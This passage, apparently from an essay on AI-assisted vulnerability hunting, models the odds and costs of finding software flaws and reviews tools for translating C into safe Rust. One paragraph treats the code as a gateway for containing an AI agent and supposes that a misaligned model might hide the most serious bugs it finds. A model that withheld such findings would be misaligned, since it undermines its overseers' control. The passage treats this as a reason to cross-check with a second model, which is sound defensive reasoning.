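In the OpenBSD search, one run in a thousand found the worst flaw, and each run cost about $20. That suggests p = 0.001, but an estimate from a single event is imprecise. The table compares a program with ten flaws to one with three, which is roughly how many of the ten would remain in a memory-safe language.

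| Runs | Cost | Ten flaws | Three flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 10 | $200 | 10% | 3.0% |
| 100 | $2,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

When the attacker makes few attempts, the chance is close to pkn, so removing 70% of the flaws removes 70% of the risk. After a thousand runs, removing 70% of them lowers the chance by only about five percentage points, because the attacker needs just one flaw and has had many chances to find each one.

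Having fewer flaws also raises the attacker's cost. For an even chance of finding a flaw, the attacker needs 69 runs (about $1,400) if there are ten flaws and 231 runs (about $4,600) if there are three. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that, two years after a given level of AI performance debuts, its price is falling by a factor of 4.7 a year. At that rate, the $4,600 cost would fall to $1,400 in about nine months.

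The model understates the value of memory safety because it treats all flaws as equal. Suppose that seven of the ten are memory errors, any of which could give an attacker control of the whole process. A thousand runs have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one of the seven. If the component contains only safe code and everything beneath it is sound, there are no such errors to find, however many runs the attacker makes. The three logic errors remain, but each of them may expose only some of the files. Against a patient attacker, removing the only remaining memory error can therefore help more than reducing the number from ten to two.

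### Searching before the attacker does

Defenders can run the same search before they release the program. If they make N runs and fix whatever they find, a flaw helps an attacker only if the defenders missed it and the attacker's n runs find it. The probability of this is

q = (1 − p)^N × (1 − (1 − p)^n),

and the attacker finds at least one flaw with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. For an attacker who makes 1,000 runs:

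| Defenders' runs | Cost to defenders | Ten flaws at the start | Three flaws at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | over 99.9% | 95% |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | 93% | 55% |
| 3,000 | $60,000 | 27% | 9% |

After 3,000 runs, the program that started with fewer flaws is again about three times as safe. The two measures therefore work well together, because a thorough search restores the conditions in which having fewer flaws matters.

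Defenders can also check each change before it enters the program. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a review by Opus 5.5 cost 44 cents on average and took under 90 seconds. GPT-6 luna cost two cents and found 69% of the memory errors, but only 44% of the logic errors.

However, the assumption of independence is wrong. The eight models together missed 23 of the 265 flaws, while independent searches with the same success rates would have missed fewer than one. Thirteen of the 23 were logic errors. Some flaws are evidently hard for every current model, and more runs may not find them. The p in the table is best read as the chance of finding a flaw of average difficulty.

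This correlation partly helps defenders, because the flaws an attacker finds first are likely to be ones that a defender with a similar model has already found. Lbath and colleagues mention a flaw in PHP that three parties reported within six weeks in October 2026. An older estimate put the chance that someone else would rediscover a privately held flaw at about 5.7% a year. But attackers began trying to exploit the PHP flaw before the agreed publication date, so defenders have to quickly fix what they find.

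The advantage also lasts only until the next model is released. GPT-6 sol found all but four of the flaws that GPT-5.6 sol had found, and 58 more. A program that passed a thorough search in July may therefore need another in October.

An operator who wants to contain an AI agent has an unusual advantage, because the likely attacker is a model the operator can use. The gateway's programmers can have that model search their two hundred lines of code for bugs thousands of times before deployment. A misaligned model might not report the most serious bugs it finds, so the programmers should also run a different model.

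### Can AI translate the remaining C?

Finding and fixing bugs still leaves the code in C. In 2024, the US defence research agency DARPA started a programme called TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) to automate the translation. It aims to produce code like that of a skilled Rust programmer, which takes much more than changing the syntax.

C2Rust translates C into Rust by following fixed rules, and *Heimdall* (2026) describes its output as functionally correct but "pervasively unsafe". C2Rust turns C pointers into raw Rust pointers, so almost everything ends up in unsafe code and the compiler checks very little of it. Other tools then try to work out which variable owns which data and replace raw pointers with references. They reduce the unsafe code but generally can't remove it all.

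Global variables are a typical obstacle to translating C into Rust. In C, any function may change one. Rust treats this as unsafe because two threads might change it at once. The usual remedy is to pass the data to every function that needs it, which means changing those functions and everything that calls them. *ENCRUST* (Sim, 2026) therefore splits the work into two stages. A language model first translates one function at a time, with a wrapper that lets the old callers keep working, and the system undoes any step that fails. An AI agent then deals with the unsafe code that needs changes across the whole program.

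Program size is still the main limit on using language models to translate code into safe Rust. Lbath and colleagues found that models had translated programs and libraries of at most a few thousand lines, far fewer than in an operating-system kernel.

A translation can also introduce logic errors. The OpenBSD code compares packet numbers, which start again at zero after about four billion. A correct Rust version looks like this:

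```rust
fn before(a: u32, b: u32) -> bool {
    (a.wrapping_sub(b) as i32) < 0
}
```

A model might simplify the comparison to `a < b`. That version compiles and passes every test that uses a short connection, but gives the wrong answer when the numbers wrap around. Most translation systems check their results by running tests or by fuzzing both versions and comparing the outputs, and *Heimdall* points out that these checks miss any difference that no test triggers. The paper's own system instead proves that the two versions are equivalent, for small programs that run inside the Linux kernel.

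*C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026) does this for ordinary C programs. Its tool, R2C2, compiles the C and Rust versions to LLVM IR, an intermediate language that the usual C and Rust compilers share. AI agents then prove in Rocq that the Rust version can do only what the C version allows. Where the C version has undefined behaviour, any behaviour is allowed, so the Rust version may panic instead of overflowing a buffer.

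The tool proved 486 of 519 translations correct, found three that were wrong, and left 30 undecided. For each wrong translation, it gave an input that demonstrates the error. The error rate is therefore between 0.6%, if all the undecided translations are correct, and 6.4%, if they are all wrong. Checking a translation took 23 minutes and cost $2.91 on average. These are benchmark programs, and it's unclear how much more time and money a large library with many dependencies would take.

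Deleting old code that nobody needs takes less work than translating it. Lbath and colleagues report that one company used a language model with OpenSSH, a program for remote logins, to remove a fifth of the code that strangers can reach before they log in. Deletion removes logic errors as well as memory errors. Developers must be confident that nobody used the feature, but they don't have to prove that a translation behaves like the original.

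Where the old code has to stay, a proof that the Rust version behaves like the C original would catch lost behaviour such as the misreading of `kill -1` in uutils. But the Rust version would also keep every mistake the C program makes within the rules of C. A faithful translation of OpenBSD's comparison still gives the impossible answer when the numbers are too far apart, and a gateway that compares only the beginning of a path will have the same flaw in Rust.
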